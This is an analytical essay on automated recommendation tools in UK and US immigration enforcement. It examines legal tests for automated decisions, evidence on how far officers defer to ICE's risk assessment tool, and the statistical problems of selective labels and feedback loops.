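Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the Home Office's human review is inadequate and that the department "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22(1). The complaint dates from August 2025, so this argument relies on the old Article 22.

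The year before, in a dispute over a different person's request for information, the Home Office had told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC makes no automated decisions and involves neither training nor profiling. Its grounds were that officers can reject recommendations and must make a separate entry before any action is taken.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the lack of training is irrelevant. The statement about profiling is debatable, because a written rule can also evaluate a person's behaviour, for instance by using missed appointments to decide whether to recommend an interview. The department's best argument is that officers can reject recommendations. This would meet the legal test if officers examine the facts and reject recommendations when they should, but only evidence about their work can establish whether they do.

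The Commissioner accepted this description in the 2024 decision notice, but the notice concerned only whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents. The requester had argued that IPIC potentially engaged Article 22. The Commissioner treated his data protection arguments as not directly relevant to the exemption, and did not rule on whether the department complies with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Commissioner is investigating Privacy International's complaint.

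Most of that complaint would still stand if IPIC's outputs turned out not to be decisions. Its other objections, such as those about how much data the Home Office collects and how long it keeps that data, are based on duties that apply whenever an organisation processes personal data, whoever makes the decision.

### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

The most important European judgment on this question is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the model for the British article. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and passes it to lenders. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the case was difficult because the agency produced the score, but a bank used it to decide whether to enter a contract.

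The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. *The Rating of a Natural Person's Creditworthiness by a Credit Rating Agency* (2024), a law journal's note on the case, explains that this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The score need not trigger a refusal automatically. According to National Law Review's *CJEU decides use automatically generated scoring values*, it is enough that the person becomes ineligible in practice because of the score and the company then refuses them.

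By analogy, a machine-learned score for absconding could count as a decision if officers draw strongly on it when choosing whom to place under stricter supervision. The analogy is weaker for written rules like IPIC's, which produce no probability, though it would be odd if an authority could avoid the law by replacing a score of 92% with the words "consider interview". It is also weaker for a place in a queue, because an officer who opens a file may close it again, whereas a refused loan is a definite result.

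The European test can also give a different result from the British one. Suppose an officer reads each file for 20 minutes and is free to disagree with the score, but usually follows it because it has proved accurate. That could count as meaningful human involvement in Britain, but a European court might still find that the officer draws strongly on the score. British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

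### The principal-basis test in the United States

The American test determines how much oversight a federal agency's AI system needs. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to agencies in 2025. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes these as having a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The memorandum presumes that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular use isn't.

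In the inventory FedScoop examined, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It put another 46, including ELITE, in a third group for uses it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. For most of those 46, its reason was that the technology only supported the people making decisions. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition of high-impact "a pretty high definitional bar".

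Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* (January 2025) gives a broader reading, in which an output need only be an important factor in the decision, because the phrase is "a principal basis" and not "the principal basis". The article criticises DHS for treating human review as a reason to exempt a tool under an earlier memorandum with similar wording. One border system detected people and distinguished them from animals and vehicles. DHS decided that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviewed its output, although its purpose was to start a chain of events that led to finding and detaining people.

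DHS classed the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting under that earlier memorandum because the score rated an individual, and a higher rating meant closer case management. DHS reached a different conclusion about ELITE, describing its output as address data and leaving out the map that officers used to find targets. Both conclusions can follow from the test if DHS's descriptions are complete. But if officers used ELITE to choose whom or where to visit, as they testified, DHS assessed only part of what the tool did.

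The change of memorandum and administration may also explain part of the difference. The earlier memorandum covered decisions about "a specific individual or entity", which fits a personal risk score better than a map. The wording FedScoop quotes from M-25-21 has no such limit, so it could more easily cover a map used to send officers to a neighbourhood. DHS still exempted ELITE under this apparently wider definition.

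Extra scrutiny led to more bias testing of the Hurricane Score. Just Security reports that Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, found during his review that the algorithm "was not being sufficiently tested for bias in the output". Further testing found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. The memorandum does not require the same risk management for ELITE, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can challenge DHS's classification.

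They also point to the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which does not depend on the principal-basis test. If ELITE counts as a "matching program" under that law, the government must notify people and let them verify the information before taking adverse action against them. Too little information about ELITE is public to establish whether it qualifies.

### When the output is only a priority

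The four cases come out differently under the three tests. These are likely readings of the wording, since no court is known to have applied any of the tests to an immigration queue:

| | UK Article 22A | EU Article 22 after SCHUFA | US principal-basis test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers read every file in the end | Unlikely to apply unless delay does serious harm | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason | Unlikely to apply |
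| Officers read only the top tenth | Could apply to people selected for investigation if officers merely approve the list | Could apply if officers draw strongly on the ranking and investigation has serious effects | Could apply if the ranking is an important factor in choosing whom to investigate |
| The tool omits the option to end tracking | Probably applies if nobody considers that option elsewhere | Probably applies if reviewers draw strongly on the output | Probably applies if the tool uses AI |
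| A map sends officers to an area | Unlikely to protect residents whose data the tool did not use | Unlikely to protect them, for the same reason | Could apply, because the quoted wording covers actions as well as decisions |

The British test is best suited to cases where an officer approves recommendations without reviewing them. It would cover an officer who approves 60 interviews an hour without opening the files, whether a model or written rules produced the recommendations. It is less useful when a biased ranking selects someone and an officer then reads the file carefully. The officer may find a genuine reason to act, but may never see the files of people of another nationality with the same problem.

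SCHUFA focuses on the ranking itself and how heavily officials rely on it, so it is better suited to finding a decision early in the process. But the ranking must still have an effect comparable to a legal one, and an authority could argue that moving a case from 5,000th place to 50th has no such effect until an officer acts on it.

The American test could cover an influential output even if an officer gives it real thought, which is an advantage over the British one. But it applies only to AI, so a rule-based tool like IPIC might fall outside it. The agency that uses the tool also describes its output and decides whether that output is a principal basis for a decision. If the agency describes a list of targets as a list of addresses, the safeguards may not apply.

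## How far officers defer to recommendations

The British legal test depends on what officers do with a recommendation, and they can accept one for different reasons. Suppose a tool recommends interviewing a woman about her return, but her file contains a hospital letter saying she cannot fly. An officer who reads the letter but gives it too little weight because the tool recommended an interview shows *automation bias*.

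Following a tool's recommendation is *justified reliance* when its recommendations have proved right in most similar files and nothing in the current file contradicts them. Checking everything again would then waste time. Here, accepting the recommendation is wrong because the hospital letter contradicts it.

Another officer may accept the recommendation because the woman comes from a country whose citizens he distrusts, although he would have rejected the same recommendation about someone else. This is *selective adherence*, or following a tool when it matches what one already believed. A colleague may comply with a recommendation she knows is wrong because 40 files are waiting, the office has a target, or rejecting it would count against her if the case turned out badly. Training about the tool's mistakes might help the officer who underrated the letter, but it wouldn't help the one who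 already knows the recommendation is wrong.

All of these officers accept the recommendation, so a high acceptance rate can't show which kind an office employs. The rate also rises if the law leaves officers no choice, or if designers change a tool to recommend what officers were going to do anyway. Both make the record of the best-documented immigration tool harder to interpret.

### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

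Since 2012, ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whether to detain or release people it has arrested. ICE runs the RCA after officers have chosen and found someone, so it does not rank people for investigation. A supervisor makes the final decision in each case. The RCA's record is therefore evidence of how staff respond to recommendations, but not of what happens to people whom a ranking leaves out.

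The tool adds up points from official records and interview answers, then rates a person's flight risk and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. Originally, it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. ICE's designers chose the points and changed them repeatedly. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) first made the scoring method public, after information requests and a lawsuit that together took more than six years.

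Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, analysed 454,891 detention and release decisions from the records they obtained:

| Period | Decisions | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 170,437 | 73.2% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 124,543 | 77.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 159,911 | 91.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

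Deference to the tool can't explain all of this. Congress requires ICE to detain people who face certain removal charges, and they made up about 18% of the cases. An officer who accepts a recommendation to detain one of them is mostly obeying the statute. In about 22% of cases, the tool made no recommendation and a supervisor decided. Koulish and Evans report that these supervisors mostly chose to detain people without bond.

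### How ICE fitted the tool to its officers

The meaning of a score changed over the same period. In 2013, someone with 10 public-safety points and a medium flight risk had a medium public-safety rating, and the tool left the decision to a supervisor. From January 2014, the same 10 points produced a high rating, and the tool recommended detention without bond. Some changes were more lenient. For example, the tool began recommending release for people with a low public-safety rating and a medium flight risk.

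In February 2015, ICE changed the flight-risk score to match the government's new enforcement priorities. A person who had entered without authorisation after January 2014 received 14 points. Living with close family, having a settled address, military service, having an American spouse or child, and owning property each took off one point, but someone with all five still had 9 points, which was enough for a high rating. ICE also stopped recommending bond.

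ICE also told its field offices that it made the 2014 changes so that the tool would agree more closely with the decisions officers were already making, and supervisors would override it less often. Koulish and Evans point out that this made the evaluation circular. If officers detain everyone, a tool that recommends detention for everyone gets a perfect score, even if most of those people would have attended every hearing. Nobody externally validated the flight-risk scoring.

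### When officers objected

Staff who disagreed with the RCA had to enter an explanation. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used these objections to compare two versions of the tool, one in use around the 2012 presidential election and the other before the election of 2016:

| | Officers objected when public-safety risk was low | Officers objected when it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3 (124,303 cases) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
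| Version 6.3 (99,422 cases) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers clearly didn't accept whatever the screen suggested. Under the earlier version, they objected in about a third of the low-risk cases.

Objections in high-risk cases probably almost disappeared because the tool's recommendations changed, rather than because officers trusted it more. The early tool generally recommended detention with bond for high-risk people, so an officer who wanted to refuse bond had to object. The later one recommended detention without bond, so officers who wanted to refuse bond no longer had a reason to object.

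Koulish and Calvo treat the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases as a sign of *punitive bias*, a preference for harsher outcomes. Their statistical method separates the part of the gap explained by measured differences, such as flight risk and caseload, from the remainder. The remainder was 4.7 of 14.9 percentage points in the earlier version and 9.9 of 18.6 in the later one. It may reflect officers' attitudes, as Koulish and Calvo argue, but it could also reflect facts missing from the dataset that officers learned in interviews.

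The timing of the objections is more persuasive. The overall objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although ICE had not changed the version of the tool in use. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised stricter enforcement. Officers objected in an average of 26% of low-risk cases in the 44 days around that date, but in 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. The case files are unlikely to have changed so much in two days. The exact level is doubtful, because a regression in the same paper puts low-risk objections in this window at only 7.4%. Still, the jump fits selective adherence much better than automation bias, because officers' willingness to follow the same advice changed with the politics around them.

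A similar rise came in 2017, after the new administration began arresting people regardless of risk. According to Koulish and Evans, the share of recommendations that supervisors overrode for people with a low public-safety risk rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, and the override rate fell quickly. Someone who saw only the later figures might wrongly have concluded that staff had learned to trust the tool.

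### What happened when the release option disappeared

ICE made that change on 5 June 2017, which created something close to an experiment. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after it. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The policy of arresting people regardless of risk had begun months earlier, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop in June.

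Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations, but Hausman found that they almost never overrode its detention recommendations. This explains how a recommendation that officers usually rejected could still matter. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, and officers release 40 of them. If it now recommends detention for the same 100, and officers release only 2, then 38 more people stay in detention although nothing about them has changed.

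Hausman's result is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because officers may have read the new software as an instruction from management. Hausman suggests that they lacked the independence that judges have. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. On the day it removed the release option, ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of removing the option.

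Officers may also have had little evidence against the tool's recommendations. A lawyer named Belsher told The Intercept (2020) that people in ICE's initial custody process had no access to counsel, could not submit evidence and never saw the tool's rating of them. This is one lawyer's account, but if it is right, some apparent deference arose because detainees could not give officers reasons to disagree.

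### Evidence from judges

Judges also receive risk assessments when they decide about bail and sentences. Hausman collected figures from earlier research, and set beside his own they show how much the institution matters:

| | Overrode the more lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsher one |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Virtually never |
| Judges deciding on detention | 12% | Over half |
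| Judges deciding on diversion from custody | 57% | 27% |

The judges deciding on detention were mostly more lenient than their tool, while the ICE officers were harsher than theirs. The figures in both columns would be low everywhere if people simply deferred to software. We can't tell from the table who was right, because the tools and the cases also differed, but a single rate of automation bias for all public officials looks unlikely.

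Risk scores can still change judges' decisions. On 14 January 2013, Travis County in Texas went from using no research-based risk score to scoring more than three-quarters of the defendants it booked. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after that date. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money bail, and fewer defendants stayed in detention before trial. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though there were tentative signs of a small rise in non-violent offences.

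The Texas result shows that a tool can lead to more lenient decisions if its users are willing to make them. This supports the hope behind the RCA, which the Obama administration introduced partly to make detention less common. The result applies only partly to immigration enforcement, because judges don't answer to a supervisor who wants more arrests, and defendants in court can usually argue back.

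### Experiments that found little automation bias

Field studies rarely show what an official would have done without the tool, but an experiment can, because the researcher controls what each participant sees. *‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predictive policing, which recommends where or how to use police resources. The experiment varied two features of the system at once, one of which was whether it explained its recommendations. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and the explanations had no effect on trust.

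This is encouraging if the officer is right and the tool is wrong, because the officer will probably say so, but discouraging if the tool is right and the officer is prejudiced. For example, an authority might introduce a carefully tested score to stop its staff from concentrating on one nationality, and then find that they follow it for that nationality and ignore it for everyone else.

Two other experiments, outside policing, gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither experiment found automation bias. In the second, participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from a person and those from an algorithm.

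Under that comparison, people show automation bias only if they follow an algorithm more than they follow an expert. They may not do so and still trust both too much. When an immigration officer opens a recommendation in the casework system, the alternative may be a blank box rather than an expert's opinion.

The experiments' findings on prior beliefs apply best to immigration enforcement, because immigration officers, like police officers, form views over years about who is lying and who will abscond. The experiments are a poorer guide to how often officers follow recommendations. A participant judging a fictional teacher has no backlog or manager, and won't face an inquiry for a wrong answer. Officers in a busy office could therefore accept a very high share of recommendations even if the experiments find little automation bias.

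### What makes accepting easier

In IPIC, officers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Staff using the RCA also had to explain their objections, yet ICE officers still overrode most release recommendations. Having to give a reason evidently doesn't stop officers who disagree strongly, but it probably has more effect on those with only mild doubts.

Paperwork can also make officers more selective. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on street stops in New York. After the police department began requiring more documentation for each stop, officers made fewer stops and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This supports asking officers for a reason when they accept an IPIC recommendation. However, the police were justifying their own choice to stop someone, not their agreement with a tool, and a caseworker could paste the same sentence into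 every file.

The default matters because it decides the outcome when an officer has no firm opinion. According to NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, an officer who wanted to release someone after the 2017 change had to override the program manually. Before the change, the RCA had sent far more cases to a supervisor without a recommendation, so the supervisor had to choose. An enforcement tool could handle files with missing or conflicting data in the same way. This would take time, and supervisors who already favour detention or a visit would often choose it anyway, as they did at ICE.

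Little of the immigration evidence concerns whether officers see the recommendation or the file first. An officer who sees "consider interview" before opening the file may read it looking for reasons to interview. If officers had to read the file and give a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, it could only confirm or challenge that view. But the Dutch results suggest that officers who have just committed themselves to a view may ignore a correct recommendation that contradicts it.

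The order of the files could also matter. Koulish and Calvo give the example of an officer who reads about a violent offender and then judges the next, harmless person more severely. Their data only partly support this. Under the later version of the tool, the gap they call punitive bias was wider in offices that handled more high-risk cases, which fits the example. But it was also wider in offices that handled more low-risk cases, which the example doesn't explain.

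The Dutch experiment found that explanations did not change trust, but they might still help officers find mistakes. A reason such as "no appeal on record" gives a caseworker something to check with the solicitor, which a label such as "high priority" does not. To learn whether reasons that can be checked help officers catch errors, an authority would have to plant known errors in realistic files.

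### Workload and blame

Koulish and Calvo expected officers with more cases to object less, since reading a file and writing an objection both take time. Officers did object less on Fridays, which fits that expectation but could have other causes. The figures for office caseload are harder to interpret. In busier offices, the gap between objections in low-risk and high-risk cases was narrower under version 2.3 but wider under version 6.3, and this gap doesn't measure how often officers accepted everything the tool recommended. Heavy workloads may well increase acceptance, but this research doesn't establish it.

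Quotas create a stronger incentive to accept recommendations than a long queue does. A team with an arrest target, like the one in the Oregon case, gains something from every lead it follows, however weak, and nothing from those it rejects. A quota for completed reviews also counts rejections, so it encourages acceptance only if accepting is quicker than rejecting.

Officers can also be blamed when they reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If an officer releases a man against the tool's advice and he commits a crime, the record contains the advice, the officer's name and a written reason for ignoring it. If the officer detains a man who would have kept every appointment, nobody finds out, because detention prevents him from showing it. An officer who is 90% sure that a detention recommendation is mistaken can therefore still have a selfish reason to accept it.

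At ICE, supervisors reinforced this incentive by overruling more releases. The pressure is probably weaker for a British caseworker who rejects a recommendation to interview someone about voluntary return, since little can go visibly wrong. It would be stronger for someone reviewing a GPS tag. A rule protecting officers from discipline for well-reasoned rejections might help there, but only if officers believed managers would keep to it after a serious crime.

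### What reviewers leave behind

In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the tool flags 880 people wrongly and 120 correctly. If reviewers reject 10% of the wrong flags, 792 people are still investigated without cause. If they also reject 10% of the correct flags, 108 remain, and precision is 12% (108 of 900), the same as before the review.

More discerning reviewers might reject 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones. That would leave 352 wrong flags and 114 correct ones, and precision would double to about 24%. They would have rejected more than half of the tool's flags, and a manager might mistake that for obstruction.

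Selective adherence could also go unnoticed in the average rejection rate. Suppose half of the 880 wrongly flagged people have a nationality that reviewers distrust. If the reviewers reject 5% of the flags in that half and 15% in the other, they still reject 10% overall, but 418 people of the distrusted nationality go on to an investigation, compared with 374 others.

Neither the Home Office nor ICE has published the figures that would show which of these patterns applies to IPIC, the marriage triage, the Hurricane Score or ELITE. Override rates are available for the RCA, but only because researchers sued for its records. No published research is known to have tested whether those overrides were right. One test would be to compare people released against the tool's advice with people released on its advice, and count how many in each group kept their appointments. But officers virtually never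 overrode a recommendation to detain, so the RCA's records contain few people in the first group.

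## Missed cases and feedback from past investigations

Tools that select whom to investigate leave a larger gap in the records than ICE's detention tool does, because officers never open most of the files the tools don't select.

In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the tool flags 1,000, of which 120 contain a breach, and misses another 80 breaches. An officer who checked all 1,000 flagged files without error would remove every wrong flag and raise precision from 12% to 100%. Recall would stay at 60%, because the 80 missed breaches are among the 9,000 files the officer didn't see. If the officer wrongly cleared some of the 120, recall would fall.

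Wrong flags are also more likely than missed cases to be discovered in other ways. Someone wrongly called to an interview may complain or hire a lawyer, but a couple in a sham marriage who pass the triage have good reason to keep quiet.

### Selective labels

Two yes-or-no variables describe the gap. Y* is 1 if a file really contains fraud and 0 if it doesn't. Z is 1 if officers investigated the file and 0 if they didn't. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as

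Y = Z × Y*

A recorded 0 can therefore mean that officers investigated and found nothing, or that nobody looked. In immigration enforcement, Z also depends on the tool's score. If the cutoff is strictly 0.7, Z is 1 for every file that scores at least 0.7 and 0 for the rest. Researchers call this condition *selective labels*. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when doctors find out who has a disease only among the patients they send for a definitive test.

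If officers investigate every flagged file and no others, they can calculate the tool's precision but little else:

| Measure | What the records allow | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12% | 12% |
| Missed breaches | 0 to 9,000 | 80 |
| Base rate | 1.2% to 91.2% | 2% |
| Recall | 1.3% to 100% | 60% |
| Share of clean files wrongly flagged | 8.9% to 100% | 9.0% |

The records don't rule out a breach in every one of the 9,000 unopened files, however implausible that is. To narrow the ranges, the authority needs to either make an assumption about those files or open some of them. Even precision becomes uncertain if officers close some flagged files without establishing whether there was a breach.

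The authority can compare two tools' recall without knowing how many breaches there are in total. If officers investigate every file that either tool flags, and find 120 breaches among the first tool's flags and 90 among the second's, the first tool's recall is a third higher, because each recall is the number of breaches found divided by the same total.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method that uses differences between human decision-makers to compare them with a model. Some judges release more defendants than others, so the records of lenient judges show what happened to people whom a stricter judge would have detained. An immigration authority could similarly compare officers who accept nearly every recommendation with officers who reject many, if both receive similar files. It might discover breaches in files that the sceptical officers would have closed, but it would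 learn nothing about files that the tool never passed to anyone.

### Two groups with the same fraud rate

Selective labels can also make two groups look different when they aren't. In this invented example, each of two nationalities has 1,000 files, 5% of which contain fraud. Investigators check more files from one nationality than from the other, but pick them at random within each:

| | First group | Second group |
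|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files with fraud | 50 | 50 |
| Files checked | 160 | 40 |
| Frauds found | 8 | 2 |
| Fraud rate if unchecked files count as clean | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Fraud rate among checked files | 5% | 5% |

If analysts record unchecked files as clean, the first group appears to have four times the fraud rate, only because investigators checked four times as many of its files. A model trained on those records would give that group higher scores. Using only the checked files gives the right answer here, although two frauds in 40 files is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

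Checked files give a misleading fraud rate when investigators don't pick them at random. Say that 100 files in the first group have high scores and 20 of them contain fraud, while 30 of the other 900 do. Investigators check all 100 high-scoring files and find 20 frauds, then check a random 60 of the rest and find 2. The fraud rate among checked files is nearly 14% (22 of 160), although the true rate is still 5%.

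Analysts can correct this because they know each file's chance of being checked. A low-scoring file had a 1 in 15 chance, so each one checked counts as 15. The estimate is 20 + (2 × 15) = 50 frauds, or 5%. Statisticians call this weighting *Horvitz–Thompson estimation*.

The correction is impossible if investigators check none of the 900 low-scoring files. It is also unreliable if they choose the 60 using something that isn't on file, such as a neighbour's tip. If they found 10 frauds by following tips, the same calculation would produce an estimate of 170. Liu and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions formally. *Overlap* means that every kind of file has some chance of being investigated. *Missing at random* means that, among files with the same recorded facts, whether a file was investigated is unrelated to whether it contains fraud.

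A tool with a strict cutoff breaks the overlap assumption by design. This helps explain why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. That's risky in fraud work, because officers who share a prejudice also agree consistently.

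The average outcome among audited cases can be higher or lower than the true average. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the true average is 0.5 and auditors look almost entirely at the higher-scoring half of cases. The average among audited cases approaches 0.75 if outcomes rise with the score and 0.25 if they fall with it. If an authority investigated mainly high-scoring cases but fraud was more common among low-scoring ones, it would therefore find a lower rate of fraud than the true one and might conclude that fraud was rare.

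### Feedback loops in predictive policing

These errors can grow if an authority uses the results of its investigations to choose the next ones. Most of the well-known research on this is about predictive policing.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells policing software. The algorithm would have targeted black residents for extra policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. At this stage there was no feedback loop, because the algorithm's output did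 not affect the police records.

Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop by assuming that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

PredPol told Mic (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the study Mic covered involved no predictions that police had used. It also reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same skewed records.

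*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the incidents on record. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer visits the matching area. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits each area gets settles at a level that depends only on the starting balls and luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so the police may end up visiting one area nine times as often as the other and never discover that the rates are the same.

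When the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the 11% area approaches 100%. Starting from an even split, that area gains about 52.4% of the new balls, which represent recorded incidents. More balls lead to more visits, which add more balls, so the area's lead compounds. Ensign and colleagues prove that this limit exists, but approaching it may take a very long time. With rates this close, the leading area's recorded incidents must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of the other area's incidents to its own to halve. An authority that confirms a few hundred frauds a year would never get near the limit.

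Visits converge on one district faster when the difference in rates is larger. In simulations that used estimated drug-use rates for two Oakland districts and gradually dropped old records, visits converged on the busier district within 1,000 days, although its correct share of visits was 56.7%.

The loop in this model occurs only if officers go more often where the recorded count is higher, record crimes only where they go, and make no allowance for how often they went. Reports from residents weaken it because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both match the true rates, then under the formula in Ensign and colleagues about 53.6% of visits go to the 11% area, slightly more than the correct 52.4%. In their simulations, however, PredPol seemed prone to the loop even with many reported incidents.

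*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios. This growth could subside and then return, whereas in the urn model it was constant. PredPol was generally the fairest and most accurate on average, yet its bias usually grew fastest.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If officers make 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and 10% of visits to each uncover an incident, they record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves 9 in each. Weighting each incident by the inverse of the visit rate has the same effect without discarding records.

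They prove that the correction works in the urn model, and in simulations it brought PredPol's predictions close to the right shares, though with a lot of noise. An agency can apply it to the data going into a tool without changing the tool. But the correction works only if officers still visit area B sometimes and are equally good at finding crime in both areas. If they search harder in A, the corrected records will still overstate its crime rate.

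### Fraud, absconding and written rules

Immigration fraud meets the condition about records fairly well, because officials usually have to investigate a marriage to establish that it is a sham. It is less clear whether they feed the findings back into the tool. The Home Office trained its marriage model on past referrals, but public accounts don't show whether it retrains the model on couples the model selected.

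If it does, how it treats unchecked couples matters most. Counting them all as genuine would raise the scores of whichever nationality investigators checked most, as in the two-group example. Training only on investigated couples would avoid that, because investigating more couples wouldn't by itself raise the fraud rate, but the model would still learn almost nothing about couples it always passes.

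Martha Dark of Foxglove told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the withdrawn visa-streaming tool created a loop, in which past refusals justified keeping a country on the list of undesirable nations, which led to more refusals. This is a campaigner's allegation, not a measurement. If she is right, the loop could be stronger than the one in policing, because officials create refusals themselves, whereas police officers have to find a crime. For example, if two countries' applicants are equally deserving but officials refuse 15% of applications from the red-rated country and 5% from the other, the next year's figures will show three times as many refusals per application for the red-rated country and will appear to confirm its rating.

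Absconding is different because a missed check-in goes on record without an investigation. An authority therefore learns outcomes for everyone under supervision, including people with low scores, but not for people in detention, who can't abscond. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar pattern in bail, where officials see whether someone reoffends only if they release them. It also describes child welfare, where, as with marriage fraud, officials see some outcomes only in the cases they decide to investigate.

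Supervision can raise or lower later absconding scores. Closer tracking records more violations, which may raise scores, but it may also stop people from absconding. If it does, a model trained on the results would give similar people lower scores and recommend looser supervision.

Written rules such as IPIC's aren't retrained automatically, but officials can create a slower feedback loop by revising them in response to results. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, note that insurers' expert rules have the same selection bias as models, since insurers confirm fraud only in claims they investigate. If officials write a rule to favour restaurants because past visits to them led to arrests, next year's arrests will support the rule. Someone may notice this and stop, which is an advantage over automatic retraining. But officials who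 change filters from week to week may not record each file's chance of selection, which analysts need to calculate the weights.

Revising rules based on rejections may also make them steadily narrower. Caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations may lead to new exclusions, but nobody sends similar feedback about people the rules missed. Suppose a rule selects 1,000 people, 700 of them correctly, and officials add an exclusion that removes 200 wrong recommendations and 50 correct ones. The share of correct recommendations rises from 70% to about 87% (650 of 750), but the 50 people wrongly excluded no longer appear among the recommendations. The Home Office's annual check of a random sample of data from its rules would reveal such losses only if the sample included people the rules had left out.

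The evidence of feedback loops from immigration enforcement is less exact than the proofs and simulations. In 2015, British inspectors called the focus on high-street businesses "self-reinforcing", which fits the theory, but they didn't measure how much earlier visits caused later ones. Tip-offs from the public prompted more than half of visits in the following years and could have produced much of the same pattern. In the urn model, reports weaken the loop, but don't remove it, because they match the true crime rates. Tip-offs that mostly concern restaurants would not weaken it in this way.

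### Mixing targeted and random investigations

An authority can fill the gap by choosing some files at random, including files with low scores. This gives every file a known chance of selection, which the weighting requires. It also lets a model learn from cases it would otherwise exclude.

Revelas and colleagues show in a simulation that always investigating the highest-scoring insurance claim can prevent a model from learning how much each characteristic of a claim contributes to fraud. Fraud depended on two characteristics, each measured from 0 to 1 and each with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the highest-scoring claim picked only claims with both characteristics at 1. After 1,000 investigations, it could estimate the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. An insurer that chose claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of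 fraud, recovered both weights. Revelas and colleagues conjecture conditions under which a selection method will recover the true weights, but leave the proof for their own method to future work.

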